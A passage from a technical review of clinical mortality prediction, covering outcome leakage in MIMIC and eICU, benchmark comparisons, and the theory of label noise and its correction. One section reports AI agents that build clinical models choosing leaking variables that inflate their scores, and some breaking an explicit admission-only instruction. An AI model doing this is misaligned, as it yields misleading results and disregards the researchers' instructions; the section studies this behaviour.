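3. After her death, a coder reads the notes and enters codes for pneumonia, kidney failure, cardiac arrest and palliative care.
4. The researcher links these codes to her other data by admission number. The diagnosis table has no times, so all four codes enter the feature vector that is supposed to describe hour 24.
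5. The model learns that patients with a code for cardiac arrest or palliative care usually die. The test patients have such codes too, so it scores well.
6. In a hospital, the model would have to predict at hour 24, when nobody has entered the last three codes. Most of its apparent skill would disappear.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how well diagnosis codes alone predict death. They used 422,534 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death. They trained three standard models on the codes from earlier admissions and tested them on later ones. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for boosted trees and 0.971 for a random forest.

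A code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. The do-not-resuscitate code was the most important feature for the boosted trees and the second most important for the random forest. Codes can also indicate that a patient did well. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in importance for the boosted trees, possibly because staff record such minor problems when the patient has no worse ones.

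Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, starting with those cited most often per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as predictors. According to the documentation for both databases, these codes are assigned after discharge.

Neither result shows how much each of the 37 papers overstated its score. Some codes describe conditions that doctors knew about on arrival, such as diabetes or metastatic cancer, and leakage would inflate a paper's score less if it used only those. The 0.976 also comes from all hospital admissions, most of them low-risk, and such a mixed group is easier to rank than ICU patients. But a fair forecast can't use codes for brain death and palliative care, so any same-admission score from a model that had access to them is suspect.

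One possible remedy, about which researchers disagree, is to rely on the flags that some hospital systems give to diagnoses present on admission. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats flagged diagnoses in its Chinese hospital data as known at admission. Ramadan and colleagues warn that coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes. The flag would be correct even for an infection that the patient had on arrival but nobody identified until day 3. MIMIC has no such flag, so its users would do better to take codes only from earlier admissions.

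### Other information from after the prediction

Total length of stay leaks in the same way, because nobody knows it until the patient leaves or dies. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports this error in an earlier version of its ICU mortality model, which represented each visit by age, sex and total ICU length of stay. All stays in the data lasted at least 48 hours, and longer ones were associated with death. The researchers found the error in an audit, removed the variable and replaced all their earlier results.

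The time window can also depend on the outcome. Two of the experiments that Johnson and colleagues rebuilt used a five-hour window that began 17 hours before the patient died or left the ICU. Researchers can identify that window only in a finished record, because staff at the bedside can't know that a patient is 17 hours from death. Another experiment used data from the whole stay to predict death in hospital, and gradient boosting reached an AUROC of 0.98.

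Clinical notes can also leak the outcome. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) excludes discharge summaries and any notes written after the outcome. It also reports that only 0.85% of notes mention hospice, as evidence that explicit references to dying are rare. This evidence is weak, since a note can say "comfort measures only" or describe a family meeting without mentioning hospice.

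### Treatment limits and the last hours of life

A do-not-resuscitate order can have a time in the chart, unlike a diagnosis code for the same thing. A model that predicts at hour 24 can use an order written at hour 10 without leakage in the strict sense. Its predictions then partly reflect the doctors' own judgment, as they do in models on SUPPORT that include the dataset's survival estimates. An order from day 5 is leakage in a model meant to predict on day 1.

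Measurements taken shortly before death raise a similar problem. Wang and colleagues criticise the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues for counting deaths from the moment its 48-hour window ends, with no gap. If a patient dies at hour 48.5, the model's inputs probably include the last attempts to save him, and its warning gives the staff no new information. MIMIC-Extract therefore uses the first 24 hours of data and includes only patients with at least 30 hours. The six-hour gap also gives staff time to respond.

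Johnson and colleagues' reconstruction of that benchmark had 45,493 stays and apparently no 48-hour minimum, so some patients died inside the window and their features ran up to the moment of death. Gradient boosting scored 0.94 on it, compared with a published 0.86, and part of that difference must come from these patients.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, measured the effect of late information directly by predicting death in hospital from either the first 48 hours or the full stay. They used a health-record foundation model, which learns from many patients' records to predict the next event and which researchers can then adapt to other tasks. They fitted simple classifiers to three inputs: the model's internal representation of each patient, a sparse version of that representation in which only a few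 of many features are active at once, and plain counts of the events in the record.

| Input to the classifier | MIMIC-IV, 48 hours | MIMIC-IV, full stay | eICU, 48 hours | eICU, full stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | 0.914 | 0.975 | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| Sparse features | 0.836 | 0.997 | 0.871 | 0.998 |
| Event counts | 0.864 | 0.945 | 0.827 | 0.855 |

Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the higher full-stay scores to events near the end, such as comfort-care orders, withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory results of dying patients. The records seem to contain a marker for death itself, which the researchers removed from the event counts. If the marker remained in the other two inputs, it alone could explain a score of 0.998.

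Leakage changed the ranking of the methods as well as their scores, so a researcher who tested only on full stays would have chosen the wrong method. The sparse features were the best input in both databases when the full stay was used, but the worst, behind a simple count of events, with 48 hours of data from MIMIC-IV.

*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) instead proposes changing the outcome to contact with palliative care, transfer to it, or death, which moves the event back to the decision to stop treatment. If a model predicts death only as staff disconnect the ventilator, after the family has made that decision, it predicts what they already know. However, the new label would depend even more on each hospital's habits, and some patients see a palliative care team while still receiving full treatment. *A Comprehensive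 Evaluation of Multi-task Learning and Multi-task Pre-training* (2020) treats changes to do-not-resuscitate and comfort-care status in MIMIC-III as separate outcomes to predict, alongside death.

### AI agents that choose leaking variables

Researchers now have AI agents build entire clinical models, including choosing the variables. Bao and colleagues tested whether agents avoid leakage when they predict death in hospital. In September 2026, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose at least one leaking variable in all ten runs when their instructions didn't rule it out. When told to use only what was known at admission, neither chose a leaking variable in any of ten runs. Claude Fable 5.1, run once under each set of instructions, had no leakage in either run. The admission-only instruction had been less reliable with the models tested in August, when DeepSeek-chat broke it in nine of ten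 runs and GPT-4o in four.

A simple program that keeps adding whichever variable most improves the AUROC also selects variables that leak the outcome, because they improve it. The cause therefore isn't specific to language models.

A model can have leakage even when its AUROC looks ordinary. Bao and colleagues found that leakage raised the AUROC only slightly but had a larger effect on the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUPRC averages the share of flagged patients who have the outcome over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, compared with an AUROC of 0.5. On artificial records with a death rate of about 8%, one model's AUPRC was 0.45 with the leaking variables and 0.27 without them. Listing when each variable became available is a more dependable check than the AUROC, and Bao and colleagues caught the leaking variables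 this way even after renaming them.

### Current scores

For each study, the table gives the highest AUROC for the outcome and time window shown.

| Study and data | Outcome | Window | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 24 hours | 0.876 |
| Sainsbury and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | Death in hospital | 48 hours | 0.914 |
| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, eICU | Death in hospital | 24 hours | 0.837 |
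| Sainsbury and colleagues, eICU | Death in hospital | 48 hours | 0.880 |
| Yèche and colleagues, HiRID | Death in the ICU | 24 hours | 0.908 |

The two scores from 2026 are the highest for hospital death in the table, but this doesn't show how much the foundation model contributed. In eICU, the newer study uses twice as many hours of data as the older one. The extra day alone raised the older study's scores from 0.800 to 0.823 for logistic regression and from 0.825 to 0.853 for its basic neural network. For comparison, SAPS II reached 0.86 on its own test patients in 1993.

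Studies of language models are also hard to compare. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction* tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma, a medical language model, on MIMIC-III patients, about 13% of whom die in hospital. It also uses clinical notes, which the benchmarks in the table leave out, so a higher score could come from the doctors' written opinions rather than from a better model. *Representation Before Training* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate future medical events, tests predictions of death between hours 24 and 48 of a hospital stay, which occurred in 238 of its 85,057 test admissions (0.3%). An AUPRC at that prevalence is barely comparable to one from a benchmark where 13% of patients die.

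### Model differences compared with label and cohort differences

Johnson and colleagues fitted the same two models, gradient boosting and logistic regression, to all the reconstructed datasets, so the results can be compared directly. In the 22 experiments on hospital death, the median difference between the two models' scores was 0.019. Gradient boosting's score ranged from 0.790 in patients with sepsis to 0.982 in the experiment that used whole stays. The score therefore varied about ten times as much with the choice of patients and time window as with the choice of model. Even with the same 11,648 patients, extending the window from 24 to 72 hours raised gradient boosting's score from 0.906 to 0.931.

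The choice of label has an effect of similar size. In MIMIC-Extract, the three models' scores differ by at most 0.020 when they predict death in hospital. Switching the outcome to death in the ICU raises logistic regression's score from 0.856 to 0.887, higher than any of the three models' scores for hospital death. Death in the ICU is probably easier to predict because it tends to come sooner.

Reported AUROCs for severity scores in eICU vary in the same way. Nyambod and colleagues reported 0.866 for APACHE IVa, and Sheikhalishahi and colleagues reported 0.773 for APACHE in their benchmark. The two studies may not have used the same version of the score, but much of the gap probably comes from the 48-hour rule, which removes patients who die or recover quickly. With 24 hours of data, the benchmark's best model beat APACHE by 0.064, less than the 0.093 difference between the two APACHE results.

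Models can still differ by more than this on the same test. On 48 hours of MIMIC-IV data, the foundation model's internal representation scored 0.050 higher than event counts. On HiRID, the seven models' AUROCs range from 0.888 to 0.908, but their AUPRCs range from 0.546 to 0.626. Boosted trees with hand-made summaries of each variable's history have the highest AUPRC, above all four neural networks.

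A difference of 0.02 between two papers that use different patients or labels is not evidence that one model is better. The same difference on a shared benchmark can be real if the test set is large enough. The test set for Harutyunyan and colleagues' mortality task has only 3,236 stays, and most of the differences between their models were not statistically significant.

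## What theory says about learning and testing on wrong labels

Errors in the test labels change a model's score, and errors in the training labels can change the model. Both effects depend on how many labels are wrong and which patients are mislabeled.

### Four kinds of label noise

Class-conditional and instance-dependent noise are two of the four kinds that Nagaraj and colleagues distinguish.

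| Kind of noise | The chance of an error depends on | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | A clerk entering outcomes hits the wrong key for 1 patient in 100 |
| Class-conditional | The true outcome | Coders leave out a fifth of sepsis cases, at random, and rarely add a false one |
| Group-level | The true outcome and the patient's group | Doctors miss heart disease more often in women than in men |
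| Instance-dependent | The true outcome and any of the patient's features | A match with a death record fails more often for patients who live in another state |

The heart disease example comes from Tjandra and Wiens. Group-level noise is a simple form of instance-dependent noise, because the group is one of the patient's features. Nagaraj and colleagues' example of uniform noise is a rapid Covid test with a fixed failure rate. But if the test misses infections more often than it flags healthy people, its errors are class-conditional, because the failure rate depends on whether the patient is infected.

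*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) calls instance-dependent noise the more realistic type. But the theory is much simpler for class-conditional noise, and most exact results assume it.

### How likely an observed label is to be wrong

A label's error rates can be conditioned on the true outcome or on the observed label. Conditioned on the true outcome, the rates are m, the share of actual positives labeled negative (1 minus sensitivity), and f, the share of actual negatives labeled positive (1 minus specificity). Anyone who has only the dataset sees the observed labels, and needs to know a, the share of observed positives that are wrong (1 minus the positive predictive value), and b, the share of observed negatives that are wrong (1 minus the negative predictive value). *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* reviews these predictive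 values for outcomes taken from diagnostic codes.

Suppose that 4% of 10,000 patients go into shock, which is about the prevalence in Tjandra and Wiens's MIMIC-III task. Suppose also that the label misses 20% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other patients.

| | Observed positive | Observed negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| No shock | 96 | 9,504 | 9,600 |
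| Total | 416 | 9,584 | 10,000 |

Of the 416 observed positives, 96 are wrong, so a is 23.1%. Of the 9,584 observed negatives, 80 are wrong, so b is 0.8%. Only 1% of the patients without shock are wrongly flagged, but they make up nearly a quarter of the observed positives because patients without shock outnumber the true cases by 24 to 1.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any prevalence π:

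a = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + (1 − m)π]

b = mπ / [mπ + (1 − f)(1 − π)]

Each formula divides the share of all patients whose label has that value and is wrong by the share whose label has that value. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives the same relation.

Nagaraj and colleagues combine the two formulas in their equation 5, but the printed denominator has an indexing error. For an observed positive, its first term should be f(1 − π), the same as the numerator, but the printed version uses m instead of f. In the shock example, this error raises the denominator from 0.0416 to 0.224, lowers a from 23.1% to 4.3%, and has a negligible effect on b.

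They repeat the mistake in an appendix. It doesn't affect the amount of noise in their experiments, since they added the errors themselves and could count them. But they also use the equation to generate possible versions of the true labels. In a dataset where half the patients are positive and the label misses 40% of them, the printed equation gives a b of 40% instead of the correct 28.6%. If their code follows the printed version, it changes too many observed negatives into positives.

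### How errors in the test labels change the AUROC

To calculate the AUROC, researchers pair each observed positive with each observed negative. When some test labels are wrong, a pair may really contain two patients without shock, or two with it. The table shows how often this happens in the example, and how often a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 ranks the observed positive higher.

| Observed positive | Observed negative | Share of pairs | Observed positive ranked higher |
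|---|---|---|---|
| Has shock | No shock | 76.3% | 90% |
| No shock | No shock | 22.9% | 50% |
| Has shock | Has shock | 0.6% | 50% |
| No shock | Has shock | 0.2% | 10% |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.804, so a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as about 0.80. The two 50% entries assume class-conditional noise. Under that assumption, patients with wrong labels are a random sample of their true class, so the model's scores cannot separate them from the correctly labeled patients in that class.

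Menon and colleagues prove the general relation in their 2015 paper:

noisy AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here 1 − a − b is 0.761, and 0.761 × 0.40 is 0.304. A perfect model would score only 0.88 on these labels. If a model scored 0.92, either the assumed error rates would be too high or the errors would not be class-conditional.

When an outcome is rare, false positives lower the measured AUROC far more than missed cases do. Correcting only the 80 missed cases would give a measured AUROC of 0.82, while correcting only the 96 false positives would give 0.90, almost exactly the true value. A label that missed half of all shock cases but had no false positives would still give 0.89. An AUROC close to the true one is therefore not evidence that the label finds most of the cases. For sepsis codes, by contrast, Rhee and colleagues' chart review confirmed about 75% of the positives,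 so a is about 25%.

The factor 1 − a − b is the same for every model tested on the same labels, so class-conditional noise can't change which of two models scores higher, provided the test set is large enough. But it does shrink the difference between their scores. Models with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.87 would score 0.80 and 0.78, so researchers would need more patients to detect the difference. The same model could also score differently on two datasets with different error rates, even if it ranked patients equally well in both.

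Training is affected similarly. Under class-conditional noise, a patient with a higher true risk is more likely to have a positive observed label, so the best ranking for the noisy labels is also the best for the true outcomes. With enough data, a flexible enough model trained on the noisy labels as if they were correct can still learn the right ranking. Menon and colleagues checked this on several public datasets by adding errors to the training labels and testing on clean ones. In a spam-detection dataset, flipping 20% of the positives and 40% of the negatives lowered the AUROC from 0.975 to 0.951.

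They also prove that the balanced error, the average of the error rates among positives and negatives, is unaffected in the same sense. They find strong evidence that few other common measures have this property.

### Predicted risks under class-conditional noise

Class-conditional noise changes the size of the predictions but not their order. Among patients whose true risk is r, the share with a positive observed label is r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f, which equals 0.79r + 0.01 in the shock example.

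| True risk | Share with a positive observed label |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 40.5% |
| 90% | 72.1% |

A model fitted to these labels without correction learns the values in the second column. If doctors want to act when the true risk reaches 50%, they should set the alarm at 40.5%.

A test on labels with the same errors can't reveal the problem. The model that predicts 40.5% for these patients will appear perfectly calibrated, because 40.5% of them have positive labels. A model that predicts their true risk of 50% will appear to overestimate risk.

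Calibration depends on the outcome label in real records too. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* found that changing the definition of a cardiovascular event substantially affected the models' calibration but had little effect on how well they ranked patients.

### Correcting the loss

Researchers fit a model by minimising its average loss, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the label. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 if the prediction matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) change the loss in *Learning with Noisy Labels* so that label errors cancel out on average.

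For any prediction, let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss if the patient has the outcome and ℓ₀ the loss if not. The method replaces them with two new values, L₁ for an observed positive and L₀ for an observed negative. A patient who truly has the outcome has a positive label with probability 1 − m and a negative one with probability m. The average loss for this patient should equal ℓ₁, and the same reasoning applies to a patient without the outcome:

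(1 − m)L₁ + mL₀ = ℓ₁

fL₁ + (1 − f)L₀ = ℓ₀

Solving the two equations gives the corrected loss:

L₁ = [(1 − f)ℓ₁ − mℓ₀] / (1 − m − f)

L₀ = [(1 − m)ℓ₀ − fℓ₁] / (1 − m − f)

With the error rates from the shock example, the simple loss of 0 or 1 becomes:

| Observed label | Model predicts shock | Model predicts no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Negative | 1.01 | −0.01 |

Suppose the model predicts shock for a patient who has it. Her label is positive with probability 80%, for a loss of −0.25, and negative with probability 20%, for a loss of 1.01. The average loss is 0, as it should be for a correct prediction. If the model predicts no shock, the average loss is 1.

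The correction works only on average, and it doesn't identify the patients with wrong labels. It also makes the losses more variable, so the model needs more data, especially when m + f is close to 1.

Both formulas contain m and f, so the researcher has to know the noise rates. Suppose she assumes that the label misses 40% of cases when it actually misses 20%. Among patients with a true risk of 50%, the share of positive labels is 40.5%, and her correction turns this into a risk of (0.405 − 0.01) / 0.59, or 67%. The mistake would lead doctors to treat some patients too early.

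Natarajan and colleagues' proofs assume that the error rates are known. In their experiments, they tried different rates and kept those that gave the best accuracy on held-out data. The held-out labels contained the same kind of errors, so when m and f differ, this procedure can favour a model that reproduces the errors. They report that their methods tolerate wrong rates fairly well on six small benchmark datasets. But they measured accuracy, which depends only on whether each prediction falls on the right side of a threshold, so the result is weak evidence that the predicted risks would also be reliable.

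Menon and colleagues' 2015 paper shows how to estimate m, the share of cases the label misses, and f, the share of non-cases it marks as cases, from the noisy data. In a well-fitted model, the highest predicted risk is 1 − m if some patients are certain to have the outcome, and the lowest is f if some are certain not to have it. Many ICU patients have almost no chance of developing shock in the next few hours, but probably none is certain to develop it. If the highest true risk is 60%, m is 20% and f is 1%, the highest predicted risk is 48.4%, and the method estimates m as 52%.

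Checking a sample of charts gives better estimates of the error rates, although the reviewers also make mistakes. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests face the same problem. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three correction methods that need the sensitivity and specificity of the reference test. The methods also assume that, among patients with the same true condition, the errors of the new test are unrelated to those of the reference test.

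### Noise that reverses the ranking of models

Unlike class-conditional noise, instance-dependent noise can make the worse of two models score higher. The table uses a simplified one-year mortality label for MIMIC-III that includes every death among patients charted in CareVue but only 40% of deaths among those charted in MetaVision. Each row has 500 patients.

| Patients | True deaths | Recorded deaths |
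|---|---|---|
| Severe illness, CareVue | 200 | 200 |
| Mild illness, CareVue | 50 | 50 |
| Severe illness, MetaVision | 200 | 80 |
| Mild illness, MetaVision | 50 | 20 |

One model ranks patients only by severity. The other gives severity and charting software equal weight, so it puts severely ill CareVue patients first and mildly ill MetaVision patients last, with the other two groups tied in between.

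| Model | AUROC on true deaths | AUROC on recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Severity and software | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The second model ranks patients less accurately but scores higher, because it underestimates the risk of the patients whose deaths are missing from the labels.

Studies of diagnostic tests support the same conclusion. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, errors in the reference usually make a test look less accurate than it is if the test's own errors are unrelated to them, but can make it look more accurate if the two sets of errors are strongly correlated. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two tests and found that the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were badly biased only when one test's errors closely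 followed the reference's and the other's didn't.

More data doesn't necessarily correct for wrong labels. Suppose true mortality is 40% among severely ill MetaVision patients and 10% among mildly ill CareVue patients, but the dataset records only a fifth of the MetaVision deaths and all of the CareVue deaths. Recorded mortality would then be 8% for the severely ill group and 10% for the mildly ill group. A model trained on unlimited data of this kind would rank the severely ill MetaVision patients lower, although their true risk is four times as high.

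Some kinds of instance-dependent noise leave the ranking unchanged. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that this holds if the error rates depend only on the patient's true risk and are highest near a risk of 50%, and if the chance of missing a positive minus the chance of wrongly flagging a negative doesn't increase with risk. Errors by doctors who struggle mainly with borderline cases might fit these conditions. Errors caused by charting software or a failed name match don't, because two patients with the same prognosis can have very different error rates.

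Their 2016 paper has another encouraging result, for models that give only a yes-or-no answer. If each patient's label is equally likely to be wrong whichever outcome is true, and this chance is below 50% for every patient, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true outcomes. Death labels rarely meet this condition, because registers miss deaths far more often than they list living people as dead.

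The result also applies only if the model answers "yes" above a risk of 50%, and many hospital alarms use a lower threshold. Suppose two patients each have a true risk of 10%, but the noise rate is 5% for one and 20% for the other. Their chances of a positive label are 14% and 26%, so an alarm set at 20% would sound only for the second patient.

The corrected loss still works under instance-dependent noise if it uses each patient's own values of m and f, but nobody knows those values. Tjandra and Wiens instead use a small set of patients whose true outcomes are known, for instance from chart review. A second network learns from this set how likely each observed label is to be correct, and the main model gives more weight to labels that are probably correct. The patients in this set need to be representative, or the second network will learn the wrong pattern of errors.

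*Label Noise* (2024) proves that, for instance-dependent noise, training as if the labels were correct is nearly the best strategy in the worst case. A researcher who knows something about the errors may be able to do better. The proof concerns accuracy on the true outcomes, so it is no reason to trust a test on noisy labels.

*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the highest AUROC that any model could reach on a task when the labels are probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, even if those probabilities contain errors. But the method doesn't cover arbitrary instance-dependent noise, so it isn't reliable for the MIMIC-III label in this example.

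### Regret and susceptibility

Nagaraj and colleagues use the word "regret" for a prediction whose correctness is misjudged because of label noise. For each patient, regret is 1 if the prediction matches either the observed label or the true outcome but not both, and 0 otherwise.

Mrs Hale, the invented patient with pneumonia, died on day 49. The table shows each possible prediction of death within 90 days, first with the correct label and then with the label she gets if the match to her death record fails.

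| Observed label | Prediction | Appears | Really is | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Death | Right | Right | 0 |
| Death | Survival | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Survival | Death | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Survival | Survival | Right | Wrong | 1 |

Regret is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is correct, whatever the model predicts. A wrong label is the opposite of the true outcome, so any yes-or-no prediction matches exactly one of them. When the label is correct, the two questions are the same.

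This explains Nagaraj and colleagues' result that a patient's expected regret equals the probability that the label is wrong. (Their proof misprints the factor 2(2q − 1) as 2(q − 1), where q is that probability, but the result is correct.) The equality fails with more than two possible labels, because regret can then be 0 even when the label is wrong. For example, if a patient's true grade is C, the label is A and the model predicts E, the prediction is wrong whether it is compared with the label or the true grade, so regret is 0.

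In the shock example, 80 cases are missing and 96 positives are false, so regret is 176 out of 10,000, or 1.76%, for both a perfect model and a coin toss. Regret measures the noise in the dataset, so it can't show which model is better.

Training with the corrected loss doesn't reduce regret either. Nagaraj and colleagues use the corrected loss to define an apparent mistake for models trained this way. Taken literally, this definition would count every prediction as regretful, because the corrected values in the example, such as −0.25 and 1.01, are never exactly 0 or 1. They report identical regret with and without the correction, which suggests that they compared predictions with the observed labels in both cases.

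The model does affect which kind of regret occurs. Nagaraj and colleagues call the last row of the table overreliance, because the prediction looks right but is wrong. In the row above it, the model correctly predicts that Mrs Hale will die, but a researcher who trusts the label will count the prediction as a mistake.

Susceptibility is the share of patients whose labels have any chance of being wrong. In the shock example it is 100%, because both positive and negative labels can be wrong. If the only errors were missed cases, every patient with a negative label would be susceptible. Of the 10,000 patients, 9,680 would be susceptible, although only 80 of them would have a wrong label.

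Nagaraj and colleagues describe these patients as subject to a "lottery of mistakes". The odds in this lottery are far from equal, even under class-conditional noise. Applying Bayes' rule with each patient's own true risk in place of the prevalence gives the following probabilities that a label is wrong:

| True risk of shock | Observed negative is wrong | Observed positive is wrong |
|---|---|---|
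| 1% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 60% | 23% | 0.8% |

A reviewer who has time to read only a few charts should therefore start with high-risk patients labeled negative and low-risk patients labeled positive. In practice, a model has to estimate the risks, and if it was trained on labels with instance-dependent noise, it may have learned to give patients with missing outcomes a low risk. The reviewer would then reach those patients last.

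Regret also describes only patients who already have an observed label. A new ICU patient has none, so her doctors can't misjudge a prediction by comparing it with one. They need to know how often the model is wrong about the true outcome for patients like her, and that error rate can differ greatly between two models with the same regret.

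## Experiments that add errors to the labels on purpose

Nobody knows which labels in MIMIC or eICU are wrong, so researchers can't check directly whether a correction for label noise has worked. Many therefore take a public dataset, treat its labels as correct, change some of them and train models on the altered data. They can then score the models against the original labels.

### Turning recorded deaths into survivals

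Nagaraj and colleagues ran this experiment on five datasets used to predict death or survival: shock_mimic, shock_eicu, the SAPS II data, SUPPORT and a set of lung cancer patients from an American cancer registry. They changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative and left the negative labels alone, as if the records omitted some deaths but never listed a living person as dead.

They trained logistic regression and a neural network on each version of the data, once as if the labels were correct and once with Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, which adjusts for known error rates. The table gives the share of predictions that disagree with the original labels, first without the correction and then with it.

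| Dataset | Logistic regression, 5% changed | Logistic regression, 20% | Logistic regression, 40% | Neural network, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shock_mimic | 20.8%, 20.2% | 25.0%, 20.3% | 34.9%, 20.1% | 32.7%, 22.1% |
| shock_eicu | 24.4%, 23.5% | 27.1%, 24.6% | 41.0%, 24.3% | 37.5%, 26.2% |
| SAPS II | 19.5%, 19.0% | 23.2%, 19.1% | 33.2%, 19.4% | 24.0%, 18.9% |
| SUPPORT | 33.1%, 33.7% | 36.7%, 33.7% | 44.2%, 33.9% | 39.4%, 35.7% |
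| Lung cancer | 31.7%, 30.8% | 33.7%, 30.8% | 43.0%, 31.1% | 37.7%, 29.5% |

When 5% of the positive labels are missing, the correction makes little difference, and on SUPPORT it makes logistic regression slightly worse. When 40% are missing, it cuts the error from 34.9% to 20.1% on shock_mimic and from 44.2% to 33.9% on SUPPORT. Corrected logistic regression does about as well with 40% of the positive labels missing as with 5%.

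Nagaraj and colleagues gave the correction the exact error rates, which wouldn't be available in practice. The percentages also describe the patients in the training data, so they don't show how often the models would be wrong about new patients. The table has no result for unchanged labels, so readers can't tell how much harm the first 5% of errors does. That harm may not be negligible, since Wei and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which changing 2% of the labels at random significantly affected accuracy.

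Most of the improvement at 40% probably comes from changing the threshold above which the model predicts death. If the labels miss 40% of deaths, a patient with a true risk r has a recorded death with probability 0.6r. An uncorrected model learns these lower values but still predicts death only above 50%, which corresponds to a true risk above 83%. With 20% of deaths missing, the threshold corresponds to a true risk of 63%, and with 5% missing, 53%. This is why the error rises slowly at first and then quickly.

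Nagaraj and colleagues' other figures for shock_mimic support this explanation. They imply that at 40%, logistic regression without the correction missed roughly two thirds of the deaths and raised very few false alarms. With the correction, it missed about a fifth of the deaths and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the survivors.

A researcher who knew that 40% of deaths were missing could get a similar result without the corrected loss by lowering the alarm threshold from 50% to 30%. In theory, such errors don't change the ranking of patients, so the corrected model may be no better at ranking them by risk. Comparing the two models' AUROCs would test this, but the published tables include only error rates.

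Noise also changed which type of model did better. With 5% of the positive labels missing, the neural network had a lower error than logistic regression on all five datasets. With 40% missing and the correction applied, logistic regression did better on three of the five. The corrected loss varies more from patient to patient than the ordinary loss, and a flexible model is more likely to fit that variation.

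### Signs that the classes were balanced

Nagaraj and colleagues also report regret, the share of predictions misjudged as right or wrong because their labels are wrong, and susceptibility, the share of patients whose labels could be wrong. When the only errors are missing deaths, both depend only on m, the share of deaths that are missing, and π, the true mortality. Regret is mπ. Susceptibility is 1 − (1 − m)π, because any patient without a recorded death could have a wrong label.

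The researchers report a mortality of 12.8% in the SAPS II data. When 40% of the deaths are missing, the formulas give very different results at that mortality than at 50%.

| | Published figure | Expected if 12.8% died | Expected if 50% died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 19.5% | 5.1% | 20.0% |
| Susceptibility | 69.5% | 92.3% | 70.0% |

The published figures fit a mortality of about 50%, and those for the other four datasets follow the same pattern. The dataset descriptions don't mention balancing the classes, but these figures and the row counts both suggest it was done. Even half of the 20,334 SAPS II rows is more than the 7,797 patients in the description, so the description must refer to a different version of the data.

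The lung cancer data have the opposite discrepancy. The researchers describe 120,641 patients, but the dataset has 62,916 rows, so they may have balanced it by removing patients. They also report that 16.9% of these patients died within five years, but this is probably the share who survived, since lung cancer kills most patients within that time.

Balancing the classes makes the effect of noise look much larger than it would be in an ICU. If 12.8% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is wrong 12.8% of the time, which is lower than any error rate that Nagaraj and colleagues report for the SAPS II data. An uncorrected model that predicts too few deaths would therefore lose little accuracy, even though it would be useless for finding patients at risk.

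Duplicated patients would also make the noise easier to overcome. The positive rows in shock_mimic seem to come from about 1,200 deaths, or roughly six rows for each. If these rows are exact copies and the researchers changed each label separately, the chance that all six copies of a patient have the wrong label is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%, so nearly every patient who died would keep at least one correct label. In a real dataset, a patient whose death is missing has no second copy with the correct label.

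Overreliance, where a prediction looks right but is wrong, is one kind of regret, so it can't be more common than regret. Yet for uncorrected logistic regression on the lung cancer data at 40%, the paper gives 23.4% for overreliance and 19.7% for regret. The numbers fit if the overreliance figures are shares of the predictions that look right, instead of shares of all patients as the paper says. Overreliance then affects about 16% of patients in this example.

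Everyone in the dataset has lung cancer, and the outcome is death within five years, so the error is predicting survival for a patient who died. Nagaraj and colleagues instead describe these patients as having cancer that the model failed to detect.

### Retraining on plausible clean datasets

The corrected loss can't identify which labels are wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which estimates how doubtful each prediction is:

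1. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an observed label is wrong.
2. Change each label at random with that probability, to produce one version of what the correct labels might have been.
3. Discard the version if the share of changed labels differs from the expected share by more than 10%. With an expected share of 10%, for example, the method accepts anything between 9% and 11%.
4. Train a model on each version that remains, until there are 100 models.
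5. For each patient, count how many of the 100 models make a prediction that disagrees with the label in their own version of the data. This share is the patient's ambiguity.

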